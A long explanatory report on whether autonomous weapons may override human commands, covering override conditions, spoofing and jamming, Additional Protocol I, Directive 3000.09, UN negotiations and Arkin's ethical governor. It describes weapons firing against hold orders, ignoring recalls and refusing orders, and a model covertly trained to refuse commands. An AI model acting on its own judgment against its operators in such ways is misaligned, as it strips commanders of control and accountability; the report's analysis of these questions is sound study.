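# When an autonomous weapon may override a human command: conditions set in advance, their certification, and the effects of spoofing and irreversibility

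## What it means for a weapon to override a human command

Once switched on, a lethal autonomous weapon can find, choose and attack a target without human involvement. Israel's Harpy drone has detected and destroyed enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) treats it as arguably autonomous. Most debate about such weapons concerns how people can keep control of them. A narrower question is whether a weapon should ever depart from a human command under conditions that people wrote down before the mission.

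A weapon can override a human command in two ways. An *override to withhold fire* occurs when the weapon refuses, delays or breaks off an attack that a human ordered. An *override to fire* occurs when it attacks without a required human approval or against a human order to hold. No weapon with a general power to do either is publicly known to be in service.

### Approval, supervision and neither

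States have not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from a United Nations expert group, provisionally defines one as a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This includes a weapon even if a human set the parameters of its targets beforehand. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, urged states not to weaken the group's definition. The talks have not yet produced binding rules, and a November 2026 meeting left open whether they will, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

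The American definition of an autonomous weapon, in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is close to the UN one. Both depend on whether a person or the weapon selects the target. Even with sophisticated guidance, a missile that steers itself onto a tank that a soldier chose is only semi-autonomous.

The human role comes in degrees. Under human approval, a program picks a target but attacks only after a person approves. Under human supervision, the program picks and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it; this is an *operator-supervised weapon*. With neither, the program attacks according to goals that people set at the start, with no further human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, place these arrangements at the bottom of a five-step ladder of human control, below two steps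 on which a person chooses the target. Other writers speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

Different definitions can put the same weapon in different categories. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes a sentry gun that shoots at anything moving in an area. It classes the gun as out of the loop because the gun selects and engages targets by itself, even though the commander can switch it off. Under the Pentagon's definitions, the same gun could count as operator-supervised if its operator can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.

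Human approval is also often required by policy rather than by technical limits. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as able to run a whole attack with an operator only supervising, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target, according to Just Security. A weapon like that could fire without approval if the rule were changed, even with no new technical ability.

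### A different question from the off switch

In this report, a weapon overrides a human command when it departs from what the human said, and the question is whether it may do so. Most writing on the subject uses "override" to mean a human overriding a machine. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) also uses the word this way, and calls a human's ability to stop the machine "direct control".

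Whether a weapon departs from a human command and whether a human can stop it are separate questions. A munition could reject an order to fire and still shut down immediately on command. No one can stop a missile with no radio receiver after launch, but it is still doing exactly what its crew told it to do.

The word "refuse" also needs care, since software has no will. It has an *override condition*, a test fixed before the mission that specifies what the machine must observe, and with what certainty, before it may depart from a human command. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, argued that such software is itself human control, because people defined the decision process earlier and the machine only executes it. An American delegation to the UN talks, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, made the related point that an operator who reflexively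 approves every strike exercises little judgment, whereas automation can be a way of implementing judgment.

If that is right, an override is a clash between two human instructions, an older general one and a newer specific one. One reader of the blog post doubted that programmers could control what a machine learns later. Another questioned whether a programmer's choice of software amounts to a judgment that this particular object is a lawful target. The second doubt matters a good deal for overrides because whoever wrote the condition had time to think but never saw the scene, while the commander may see the scene but have almost no time to think. Neither advantage settles whose instruction should prevail.

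The argument from earlier human decisions is also stronger for withholding fire than for firing. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye told the UN group in September 2026 that the draft rules leave room for autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised beforehand. A rule for withholding fire fits that description easily, but firing after a commander has said "hold" fits it poorly because the commander has changed the parameters.

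### Four cases

| Case | Last human instruction | What the weapon does | Kind of override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing an order to fire | "Attack" | Does not launch or shoot | To withhold fire |
| Breaking off an attack | "Attack", with the weapon already on its way | Diverts, disarms or turns back | To withhold fire |
| Firing without approval or against a hold | None, or "hold" | Attacks | To fire |
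| Ignoring a recall | "Attack", then "come back" | Carries on to the target | To fire |

A weapon that refuses to launch changes little, and the commander can use another weapon. Breaking off an attack after launch is more complicated because an explosive already in the air has to come down somewhere. A weapon that fires without approval acts before anyone has decided whether to fire, while one that fires against a hold contradicts a decision already made. A weapon that ignores a recall is in a sense obeying, since it carries out a genuine order from its commander, but it puts that order above a newer one.

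Withholding is not always the safe side. If an interceptor refuses to shoot at an incoming missile, the people underneath may die.

### Silence, a lost link and a "no"

A weapon waiting for approval may receive nothing for two different reasons, and a badly written condition can wrongly treat both as a refusal.

Silence over a working link means that a person could have answered and has not. The arrangement agreed beforehand determines what happens next. The attack goes ahead under human supervision but not under human approval. The weapon cannot detect whether the operator is thinking, overloaded or away from the screen.

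A weapon that loses its communications link cannot tell what the human wants, and the human may be trying to order it to stop. For an operator-supervised weapon, the loss also ends supervision without anyone having decided to end it. An enemy can cause the loss by jamming, so a rule that permits firing whenever the link drops gives the enemy a way to make the weapon fire.

An explicit "no" is a decision, but the weapon still has to check that it came from someone entitled to give it. *Authentication* is checking that a message or signal comes from its apparent source. *Spoofing* is feeding a system a false signal that it accepts as real.

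A weapon can continue an attack after losing its link without overriding a human command. In Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, operators chose the final targets on their screens, and Just Security reported that the drones could adjust their flight paths even after losing the pilot's signal. A drone that finishes such an attack is carrying out the operator's choice. It would be overriding the operator if it had still been waiting for approval when the link failed and attacked anyway.

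### The parts of a written condition

Amoroso and Tamburrini proposed "if-then" rules for a related purpose. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon works, and the "then" part states how much human control the law should require. An override condition has the same if-then form but needs more parts, because the machine must evaluate it alone, perhaps in seconds.

The following example and its numbers are invented. An aircraft releases a guided munition at a building that intelligence officers have listed as an enemy command post. The flight takes three minutes. Thirty seconds before impact, the munition's camera gets its first clear view of the roof, which is marked with a large red cross, the emblem of medical units. Nobody had told the planners about a hospital there. A hospital is a *protected object*, which means the law of war shields it from attack. The law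 also shields *protected persons*, such as civilians and surrendering soldiers.

| Part | What it fixes | Entry for the invented munition |
|---|---|---|
| Observable trigger | What the sensors must detect | A red cross on a white ground, at least two metres across, on the roof of the ordered building and absent from the planners' images |
| Required certainty | How sure the software must be | A score that proved right at least 95 times in 100 during testing, held for one full second |
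| Independent sources | What else must agree | Two separately developed recognition programs find the cross, and the navigation system places it on the ordered building |
| Time and area limits | When and where the rule applies | From 30 to 10 seconds before impact, for this building only |
| Default action | What the weapon does if the condition is met, or if it cannot evaluate the condition | Cross found: steer to an empty field that planners chose before launch, and disarm the fuse. View blocked: continue the attack |
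| Human reversal | How authorised people cancel the override and accept responsibility | The strike commander and a second named officer each send a coded message to resume |
| Record | What survives for investigators | Images, scores, times and messages, sent to the aircraft before the munition comes down |
| Expiry | When the permission lapses | At the end of the mission, or earlier if anyone changes the target |

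The trigger is an emblem because a camera can detect paint but not wounded people in a basement. A *false alarm* occurs when the software judges the condition to be met when it is not, for example by mistaking a red awning for a cross. If the enemy has painted a real cross on the roof of a command post, the software detects the emblem correctly but has been spoofed. Requiring two recognition programs helps prevent the false alarm but not the spoofing, since both programs use the same camera's view of the roof.

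If the munition diverts whenever it cannot see the roof, an enemy can protect any command post with smoke, but if it continues, it may strike a hospital that smoke has hidden. American policy is cautious on a related point. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot keep to its time and area limits to stop or seek input from its operator.

Here too, people seem to have little chance to reverse the weapon's decision. The rule switches off ten seconds before impact, which leaves the two officers less than twenty seconds to study an image, agree and send their codes. They would more likely let the munition divert and then decide whether to order a second strike without the rule.

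The original order may have been sound when it was given, because a target can change before the strike. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to civilian use. A building can change in the same way, which is partly why the ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The hypothetical munition is only semi-autonomous, since a human chose the building. It remains so under a rule that lets it break off the attack, but would not if a rule let it choose and attack a different building.

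Small changes to the scene produce the other cases. If the cross comes into view before release and the aircraft's software will not drop the munition, the weapon has refused an order to fire. If the commander spots the cross first and sends a recall, but the munition's software scores the message as a probable fake and flies on, the weapon has ignored a recall. If a second munition circles while waiting for approval, receives none and attacks anyway, it has fired without approval. In each case, a person or body, the *certifier*, must have accepted the rule in advance as fit for use and must answer for that decision.

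### Why people want such rules, and why others object

Human error is the most obvious reason to want overrides. The planners in the example worked from outdated information, while the munition's camera provided the most recent view of the building. The record is another reason, because people do not always report one another. *Warfare* cites research suggesting that up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Speed also matters, since a human cannot keep pace with defences such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun. Lost links are a further reason, and they are common wherever armies jam each other's radios.

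These reasons do not support both powers equally. Human error and a changed scene are mainly reasons to withhold fire, which is the concern of published designs such as the ethical governor and minimally-just AI. Speed and lost links seem to be reasons to fire, but commanders who fear that approval will come too late can more simply drop the approval requirement for certain targets before the mission, so that the weapon doesn't need to override a command. Of these reasons, only human error supports firing against an explicit order not to, as when an officer mistakes an incoming missile for a friendly aircraft and orders the defences to hold fire.

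Critics of overrides worry first about command. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House tells the Pentagon to update its policy so that AI systems "respect the chain of command". The memorandum defines that chain as one of individuals exercising authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", so a defender of overrides could reply that a weapon that refuses to strike a hospital still respects it. But that reply lets software judge what is lawful, which is what the critics object to. Amoroso and Tamburrini want humans to act as the fail-safe, to be accountable, and to be the moral agents who decide on life and death. A weapon that fires despite an order to hold takes away the human's role as fail-safe and moral agent, and makes accountability much harder to secure. The ICRC adds that autonomous attacks on people would endanger wounded and surrendering fighters,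 whom a human might recognise in time.

An enemy who learns the rule can also deceive the weapon by painting crosses on barracks. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that, in adversarial testing, learned recognition software makes errors that a human operator would easily catch.

Scale also matters, because a tired officer misjudges one building, while a badly chosen threshold copied into a thousand munitions misjudges the same kind of building every time. If the threshold wrongly withholds fire, strikes fail until someone traces the fault, but if it wrongly permits fire, people may die at many sites before anyone notices the fault.

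## What the law of war and military policy already require

The main legal and policy texts on weapons do not mention a machine that departs from a human command. They address people who give and receive orders, so readers have to infer how they apply to overrides.

The most important text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and contains the main rules on conducting attacks. The United States has never ratified it but accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. All of the texts treat the two kinds of override differently.

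| Text | Status | Override to withhold fire | Override to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I | Binding treaty | Permits it, and arguably requires it where a weapon can reliably recognise protected people or objects | Never requires it, and forbids it if the attack itself would be unlawful |
| Duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders | Customary law | Offers a model, but binds only people | Contains no equivalent duty |
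| Directive 3000.09 | US policy | Requires it when a weapon cannot keep to its limits of time and area | Does not ban it by name, but several design rules conflict with it |
| Memorandum 11 | US presidential instruction | Open to argument | Conflicts with its wording |
| Rolling text of December 2025 | UN draft, since replaced | Compatible | Hard to fit with its limits on changing a mission |

### The duty to cancel an attack

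Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Brehm (2019) writes in *Targeting people*, a note for the British group Article 36, that an attacker must therefore be able to assess the expected harm and call off the attack.

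The treaty says that an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" but does not specify who must do it, although the paragraph before addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty extends only to people who have both the authority and the practical possibility of stopping the attack. In the invented case of the munition that detects a red cross 30 seconds before impact, nobody has both. The commander has the authority but almost no time to use it. The munition can stop the attack but has no authority to do so unless someone gave it that authority before launch, for example through an override to withhold fire.

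It is harder to show that the law requires such a rule. An image that only a computer has processed is not obviously "apparent" to anyone. Armies have also long fired shells and ballistic missiles that they cannot call back, and the law does not forbid those weapons for that reason. But the Protocol obliges attackers to take all feasible precautions when they choose their weapons. Suppose an army has two munitions that differ only in that one can reliably recognise a hospital and turn away. The army would struggle to justify using the other against a building in a town, unless the better munition was scarce and needed elsewhere.

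Grimal and Pollard go much further in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*. They assert that future commanders will have to use AI as part of their duty to take precautions, and to "respect" its decisions not to follow orders. Their argument concerns future machines with enough decision-making ability to count, at first sight, as conscious. Detecting a painted cross takes far less ability, so a machine that can do it gives commanders no reason to defer to software about anything else.

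Software can assess some grounds for cancelling an attack better than others. A camera can detect an emblem or count the people in a courtyard, but it cannot establish whether harm to them would be excessive, because that depends on the military value of destroying the target. Planners could make that judgment in advance by setting a ceiling for the munition to apply, say ten visible people. If the target's value changed greatly during the flight, the ceiling would be wrong and the munition could not detect the error.

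The law on hospitals also limits when humans may cancel a weapon's diversion. A hospital can lose its protection if the enemy uses it to commit harmful acts, but the Geneva Conventions normally require the attacker to give a warning first and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to comply. Two officers with less than twenty seconds cannot do that, so if the building might be a working hospital, they could not lawfully cancel the diversion merely because they still believed a command post was inside. If the building was never a hospital, an enemy who paints a cross on it breaks the law, and the cross does not protect the building.

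### Doubt and surrender

The Protocol also requires that, in case of doubt, attackers treat a person as a civilian and presume that an object normally used for civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action. The Pentagon's law of war manual has included a similar presumption since 2023. "Doubt" has no numerical threshold, and Britain declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information.

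The invented override condition has a weakness under this rule. A cross that scored 60%, below the required 95%, would not stop the attack, even though it might leave substantial doubt about the building. A weak score does not always create real doubt, because the intelligence officers' earlier evidence also counts. But a designer who wanted to follow the law closely would base the condition on how much doubt remains about the target, rather than require near-certainty that it is protected.

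An override to fire has to meet the opposite test: there must be good grounds for treating the target as military, and any substantial doubt about a person's status rules out the attack. This test is much easier to meet for incoming missiles than for people. The autonomous weapons already in use are mostly aimed at targets that meet it easily. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes their use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. It also warns that armies are loosening these limits.

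Overriding a human command in order to fire on people is especially hard to defend because they may be surrendering. The Protocol forbids attacks on anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender or is incapacitated by wounds or sickness, as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. Besides the danger to such fighters, the ICRC points to possible violations of the ban on "no quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

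A commander may order a weapon to hold fire because of information the weapon cannot sense. If an enemy unit surrenders by radio, the commander knows, but the weapon's camera may still show armed men in a trench. If the weapon fired based on that image, it would kill people the law protects. It could also fire wrongly if a local ceasefire had just begun, although the wrong might then be breaking the agreement rather than choosing an unlawful target.

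### Orders that a soldier must refuse

Customary law obliges every combatant to disobey a manifestly unlawful order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. The duty applies only where the illegality is plain, because armies depend on obedience and a junior soldier often knows less than the officer who gives the order.

States differ on when a soldier may disobey an order. Grimal and Pollard contrast the United States, where a soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, with Germany, where an order must also respect human dignity and serve an official purpose. German legislation lets a soldier ignore an order that fails either of these two conditions, and requires the soldier to refuse an order if carrying it out would be a crime. By contrast, Grimal and Pollard find that the United States interprets the rules on precautions in attack broadly, while Germany interprets them narrowly.

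Military courts in the United States and Germany ruled differently on officers who refused to take part in the Iraq war. In 2006 First Lieutenant Ehren Watada of the US Army refused to deploy because he believed the war was illegal. The military judge ruled that the order was lawful and that the court-martial could not examine whether the war was legal. The case ended in a mistrial, and the army discharged Watada in 2009. In Germany, Major Florian Pfaff refused in 2003 to continue work on a military software project because he feared it would support the war. A lower court demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court ruled in 2005 that freedom of conscience protected his refusal.

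Neither case offers much support for a weapon that refuses orders. Both officers objected to a whole war, while an override condition can test only what sensors detect about a particular attack. If an American lieutenant may not judge the legality of a war, there is little reason to let a munition do so. Pfaff won on grounds of conscience, which software lacks. That leaves the narrow case of an order to do something specific and visibly illegal, which American and German soldiers would both have a duty to refuse.

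Some scholars doubt that even part of a soldier's duty to disobey unlawful orders can carry over to a weapon. Grimal and Pollard cite the objection that soldiers who disobey such an order must exercise agency and reason in a nuanced way. That is a good objection to calling the machine's behaviour disobedience, but a weaker one to building a weapon that can refuse unlawful attacks. The soldier's duty prevents some unlawful attacks and makes the soldier answerable for those that go ahead. A weapon could also prevent some of them, but nobody can put it on trial. The GGE on LAWS rolling text likewise states that the law of war imposes obligations on states and people, "not on machines", and that people cannot transfer their responsibility to machines.

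In law, a refusal function is a precaution taken by the people who install it, so a commander who orders an unlawful strike could not cite the weapon's failure to refuse as a defense. The function may still matter a great deal, because replacing a gun crew with software removes several people who might have refused, and an override to withhold fire could restore part of that check. The replacement would be fragile, because a government planning atrocities could delete the condition from every weapon more easily than it could overcome its soldiers' scruples.

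Soldiers have no matching duty to fire when their commander has told them to hold, and the closest thing is self-defence. Under the American standing rules of engagement, unit commanders always retain the right and the obligation to defend their units against a hostile act, even where other rules restrict the use of force. The right belongs to the commander, who may also restrict how individual members of the unit defend themselves. A commander can use it to authorise a ship's interceptor beforehand to fire at an approaching missile without further approval, but it gives the interceptor no basis for firing after the commander has said no.

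### Attacks that the law permits but does not require

The legal scholars Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue for preserving human choice even if machines come to follow the law of war better than people do. Their concern makes sense because that law mostly sets limits. Enemy soldiers are generally lawful targets while they sleep, eat or retreat, but no rule obliges anyone to shoot them. A machine that attacks whenever the law allows would kill soldiers whom a person might have spared because killing them seemed pointless or cruel.

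The poet Robert Graves described such a moment in his memoir of the First World War. He had a German soldier in his telescopic sight, saw that the man was taking a bath, and disliked the idea of shooting someone naked. The law would have permitted the shot. Graves handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the man.

A commander who orders a weapon to hold may be making an error, but may also be showing mercy, trying to preserve a truce, or judging that the target isn't worth the deaths. The weapon receives the same order in each case. If it could override a hold whenever the attack would be lawful, it would override deliberate restraint as well as mistakes. Legality alone therefore cannot justify firing against a hold order. Someone would also have to show that the commander would have wanted the attack, which is much harder to write as a test.

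However, human discretion can lead to cruelty as well as mercy. The sergeant had a choice too, as do soldiers who break the law out of anger or fear. If machines did break the law less often, they could save more lives than mercy does, and the people who would have died in unlawful attacks have a strong claim to be counted. Designers could also write restraint into the rules, for example by forbidding a weapon to attack retreating troops, but this would preserve only the kinds of mercy that someone had thought of beforehand.

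The reply is strongest for defence against uncrewed missiles and drones, because there is no enemy on board to spare and hesitation endangers the people below. The Protocol also requires governments to take precautions, as far as feasible, to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations. That may be a reason to set up automatic defences, but it does not create a duty to fire against an order to hold fire, which an officer may have given because a friendly aircraft is flying through the same airspace. The concern about human choice is mild when a weapon overrides a command by withholding fire, because a commander who still wants a lawful attack can usually order another one.

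### The American directive

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 is the most detailed public policy relevant to these questions. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack. The judgment people exercise when they write an override condition could therefore count towards the requirement, but the directive does not specify how much.

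The directive requires a weapon to stop or consult its operator when it cannot keep to its limits of time and area, which must match what the commander and operator intend. This comes close to requiring an override to withhold fire. For example, a drone ordered to destroy a vehicle inside a certain valley within an hour must not follow it into the next valley. A weapon that stops in this way is usually just following the limits in its original order. Stopping becomes an override if the commander simply ordered an attack and the designers set the limits.

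The 2023 directive has no separate rule for a lost communications link and mentions degraded communications only in its definition of a failure, alongside jamming, spoofing and software errors. Under the 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform that lost its link could not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. The current directive no longer rules out a weapon built to choose its own targets after losing contact, but such a weapon would count as autonomous and would normally need senior review.

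Allowing a weapon to fire after its operator has ordered it to hold would conflict with the directive in several ways. The directive requires clear procedures for operators to switch functions off, and it incorporates the Pentagon's AI principles, which require the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. A weapon that is allowed to ignore its operator's attempt to end an attack also no longer counts as operator-supervised.

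The directive exempts operator-supervised defences of bases, ships and vehicles from senior review when they fire only on objects, such as incoming missiles, to stop a sudden or massed attack. These weapons have the best case for a power to override human commands, but a version that could fire despite an order to hold fire would lose the exemption, because it would no longer be operator-supervised.

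A defender of the override might argue that the commander intended the attack by approving the condition. The definition of an "unintended engagement" leaves some room for this argument because it covers force against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets", but does not address cases where the commander's standing rule conflicts with the operator's latest order. The rules on switching functions off are clearer and favour the operator.

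Under the directive, refusing too often would also count as a failure, because its definition of failure includes a weapon's inability to perform as intended. The directive adds that minimising failure does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A munition that diverted at every red awning to avoid hitting hospitals would spare some of them but still fail the directive's standard.

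### The revision that has not appeared

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered the Pentagon to update its policy within 90 days. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised directive was publicly known as of early December. The 2023 rules are therefore the latest public version, and the memorandum is the best guide to how they might change.

The memorandum's requirement that AI systems respect the chain of command clearly weighs against a weapon that fires despite an order to hold. Whether it also weighs against a weapon that withholds fire depends largely on who set the condition. If a senior commander approved a rule for sparing hospitals and a junior officer then orders a strike on one, the weapon respects the chain of command by following the senior commander's rule. If the senior commander orders the strike, that defence is much weaker,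 because a person can normally replace an earlier instruction with a later one. The only remaining defence would be the memorandum's reference to a lawful objective, which would help only if the strike were unlawful.

A new directive could settle in a sentence whether a commander's latest order cancels every earlier condition or whether some conditions stay in force until a named authority lifts them. The choice would affect a growing number of weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials were already working to deadlines for the new command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months before the memo.

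### Who may build in a refusal

A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic in February 2026 raised the question of whether a supplier may restrict how the military uses its AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. It considered current models too unreliable for such weapons. The Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors, and Anthropic went to court.

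The dispute was about terms of use, and nobody had proposed a munition that would reject an order in flight. The Pentagon's position was that if the law allows a use, elected leaders and military commanders should decide on it, and a private company should have no veto. That position would apply at least as strongly to a refusal built into a weapon. A company can answer that it knows its product's limits best and need not sell the product for uses in which it expects it to fail.

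Both positions are compatible with overrides that the military itself has approved. For example, a supplier could build a function that recognises hospitals, and the armed forces could test it, set its threshold and decide who may cancel it. If the supplier instead trained a model to refuse certain commands without telling the buyer, the commander could not plan around the refusals, and no certifier would have accepted responsibility for them. A general-purpose model may also decline requests for reasons that nobody wrote down as a condition. Such behaviour is not an override condition, even when it happens to prevent an unlawful attack.

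### The United Nations talks

UN negotiators have come closest to writing rules that would directly govern overrides. Under the GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025, states should ensure that a person assesses the legal obligations and that the weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention. Letting a weapon fire despite an order to hold is hard to reconcile with these provisions. Letting it break off an attack under a rule set before launch fits them much better, provided the people responsible can also anticipate where the munition will land.

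The same text is less strict about recall. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "or" allows a weapon that nobody can recall, as long as it can make itself harmless. A weapon that received a recall command and ignored it could therefore satisfy this clause if it had a self-destruct timer, though it would still have to meet the other requirements on human control.

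The talks had not settled whether a prewritten condition counts as human control. The chair asked whether people can exercise control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, by Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament meetings. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegation later said that references to control do not require constant direct human control and create no legal standards beyond the existing law of war. On that reading, a prewritten condition could be enough.

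Later drafts replaced the December text. The ICRC welcomed the July 2026 draft because it kept practical measures for human judgment and control and required weapons to identify, select and engage targets predictably. But the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, and it dropped an earlier rule limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. If the text included both, no condition set for an override to fire could make it lawful for an autonomous weapon to attack a person.

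The expert group adopted its final report by consensus in September, as a United Nations transcript confirms. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) calls that report heavily watered down. Løvold favours a treaty and openly criticises both governments, but gives a detailed account of how the wording changed at the review conference in Geneva that November. A clear majority first backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning on the final day, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

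According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The Swiss president of the conference defended the outcome as a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

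The disagreement is partly about whether new law is necessary. Russia contends that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons, and the United States prefers voluntary norms. Most participating governments replied that the existing law was not made for automated targeting decisions. Existing law provides considerable support for overrides that withhold fire, because the duty to cancel an attack and the rule on doubt already favour stopping. It provides much less guidance on a weapon that fires at a lawful target after its commander has said no. A binding rule against that would have to come from the new instrument, and the experts must agree on it by consensus, so a single government can block it.

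## Published designs for weapons that can refuse an order

Most published designs would let a weapon withhold fire, which is also the kind of override that existing law supports most. They range from software that ran in a simulator to outlines on paper. The designs differ mainly in how much the weapon must judge for itself. Some require it to apply the law of war and the mission's orders in full, while others require it only to recognise a few things that it must not hit.

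### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his students at the Georgia Institute of Technology published the design of the ethical governor in 2009. It is named after the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine within safe limits. *Ethical Robots*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the US Army Research Office supported the project with a three-year grant of $300,000.

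The governor sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. When the software chooses an attack, the governor either allows or blocks it. Blocking an attack contradicts a human command when people have ordered the robot to attack a type of target, such as enemy convoys, and the attack fits that order.

The governor follows two kinds of written rule. A *forbidding constraint* describes attacks the robot must not make, and an *obligating constraint* describes attacks it must make. The constraints that encode the law of war stay in place from mission to mission, and two people must approve any change to them. Other constraints come from the rules of engagement, the orders that limit when and how a force may fight on a particular mission. Each constraint has a plain description and a logical formula. One constraint in the prototype protects cultural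 property and applies if the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark.

If people have authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, the governor tests a proposed attack as follows:

1. It turns sensor data, mission limits and outside intelligence into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone", the area where the mission allows attacks. It also compares its certainty about the target's identity with a threshold that people set before the mission.
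2. If the target passes the threshold, the governor checks every active forbidding constraint. A single match blocks the attack.
3. It then looks for an obligating constraint that applies, and blocks the attack if there is none.
4. It searches the available weapons and release points for the combination that would destroy the target with the least other harm. If even the best option would do too much harm, it blocks the attack.

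The third step blocks attacks that the law merely permits. This partly addresses the worry that machines would kill whenever the law allowed it, although a broad order to attack every convoy would revive it. The certainty threshold also puts the burden of proof on attacking, which fits the law's rule on doubt better than the invented munition's condition did. If smoke hid the target, the governor would hold fire, and the robot could move to get a better view.

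Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone carrying missiles and 500-pound bombs. To give the governor attacks to block, they made the drone propose an attack on every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy fighters had gathered for a funeral in a cemetery inside the kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. The scenario was based on a real case from 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral.

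In the other scenario, an enemy convoy was among a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. An obligating constraint required attacks on convoys. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building and found one that spared both. It allowed the attack, although the bomb might still have killed the people in the taxi.

Both tests show that the logic gives the intended answer when it is given correct facts. The team assumed that robots would eventually identify targets accurately in the confusion of war, and the simulation did not test this. A real drone would have to tell fighters at a funeral from other mourners before any of these constraints could help.

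### The responsibility advisor

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, describes a companion program that makes people accept responsibility for what the robot may do. Before a mission, the operator enters a name, military number and date of last training, then picks a mission that a commander has already approved. The program shows the obligating constraints one by one, and the operator must accept each before seeing the next. It then shows any forbidding constraints that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to take responsibility for the mission.

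During the mission, people can reverse the governor in either direction. Arkin and colleagues set out the four possible results.

| Governor's decision | Does the operator override it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | No | The robot cannot fire |
| Hold fire | Yes | The robot can fire |
| Permit fire | No | The robot can fire |
| Permit fire | Yes | The robot cannot fire |

In this scheme an override reverses the governor's decision, which creates a hazard if programmers follow the table literally. Suppose an operator uses the override to stop an attack that the governor has permitted. The governor keeps re-evaluating the scene, detects a hospital and withdraws permission. The override, still switched on, would then change "hold" to "fire". Programmers could prevent this by storing "stop" and "fire anyway" as separate commands, and a certifier would have to check that they had done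 so.

One operator can stop an attack at once, without giving a reason, but making the robot fire after it has refused takes two authorised people. Ideally these are the operator and an immediate superior, who each send a separate coded message in the correct order. The program lists every constraint that the attack would break, with the reasons, and the operator must tick off each one. It then reports the override to lawyers in the US military and to international authorities. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped the report to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. This procedure might suit a drone that can circle for half an hour, but it is probably too slow for a munition thirty seconds from impact.

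Arkin and colleagues allow only humans to set aside a legal limit, for a reason they take from the philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer accepts that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe may have no choice but to break the laws of war. The victims keep their rights even then, so the leader must accept the guilt of violating those rights, which a robot cannot do. If a machine dropped its own rules in an emergency, it would also be unclear who had decided to break the law. Once two people reverse a robot's refusal, Arkin and colleagues therefore no longer regard the robot as autonomous, but as an extension of the people who gave the order.

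This is a good argument against letting a machine break the law on its own initiative, but a weaker one for letting people reverse its refusals. Arkin and colleagues concede that reversing a refusal could lead to atrocities, and that designers might be wise to leave the option out so that the system can err only by not firing. Nobody could then correct a false alarm. A commander with other weapons could use those instead, but a ship with only one interceptor could be hit if the interceptor misidentified an incoming missile as an airliner and refused to fire.

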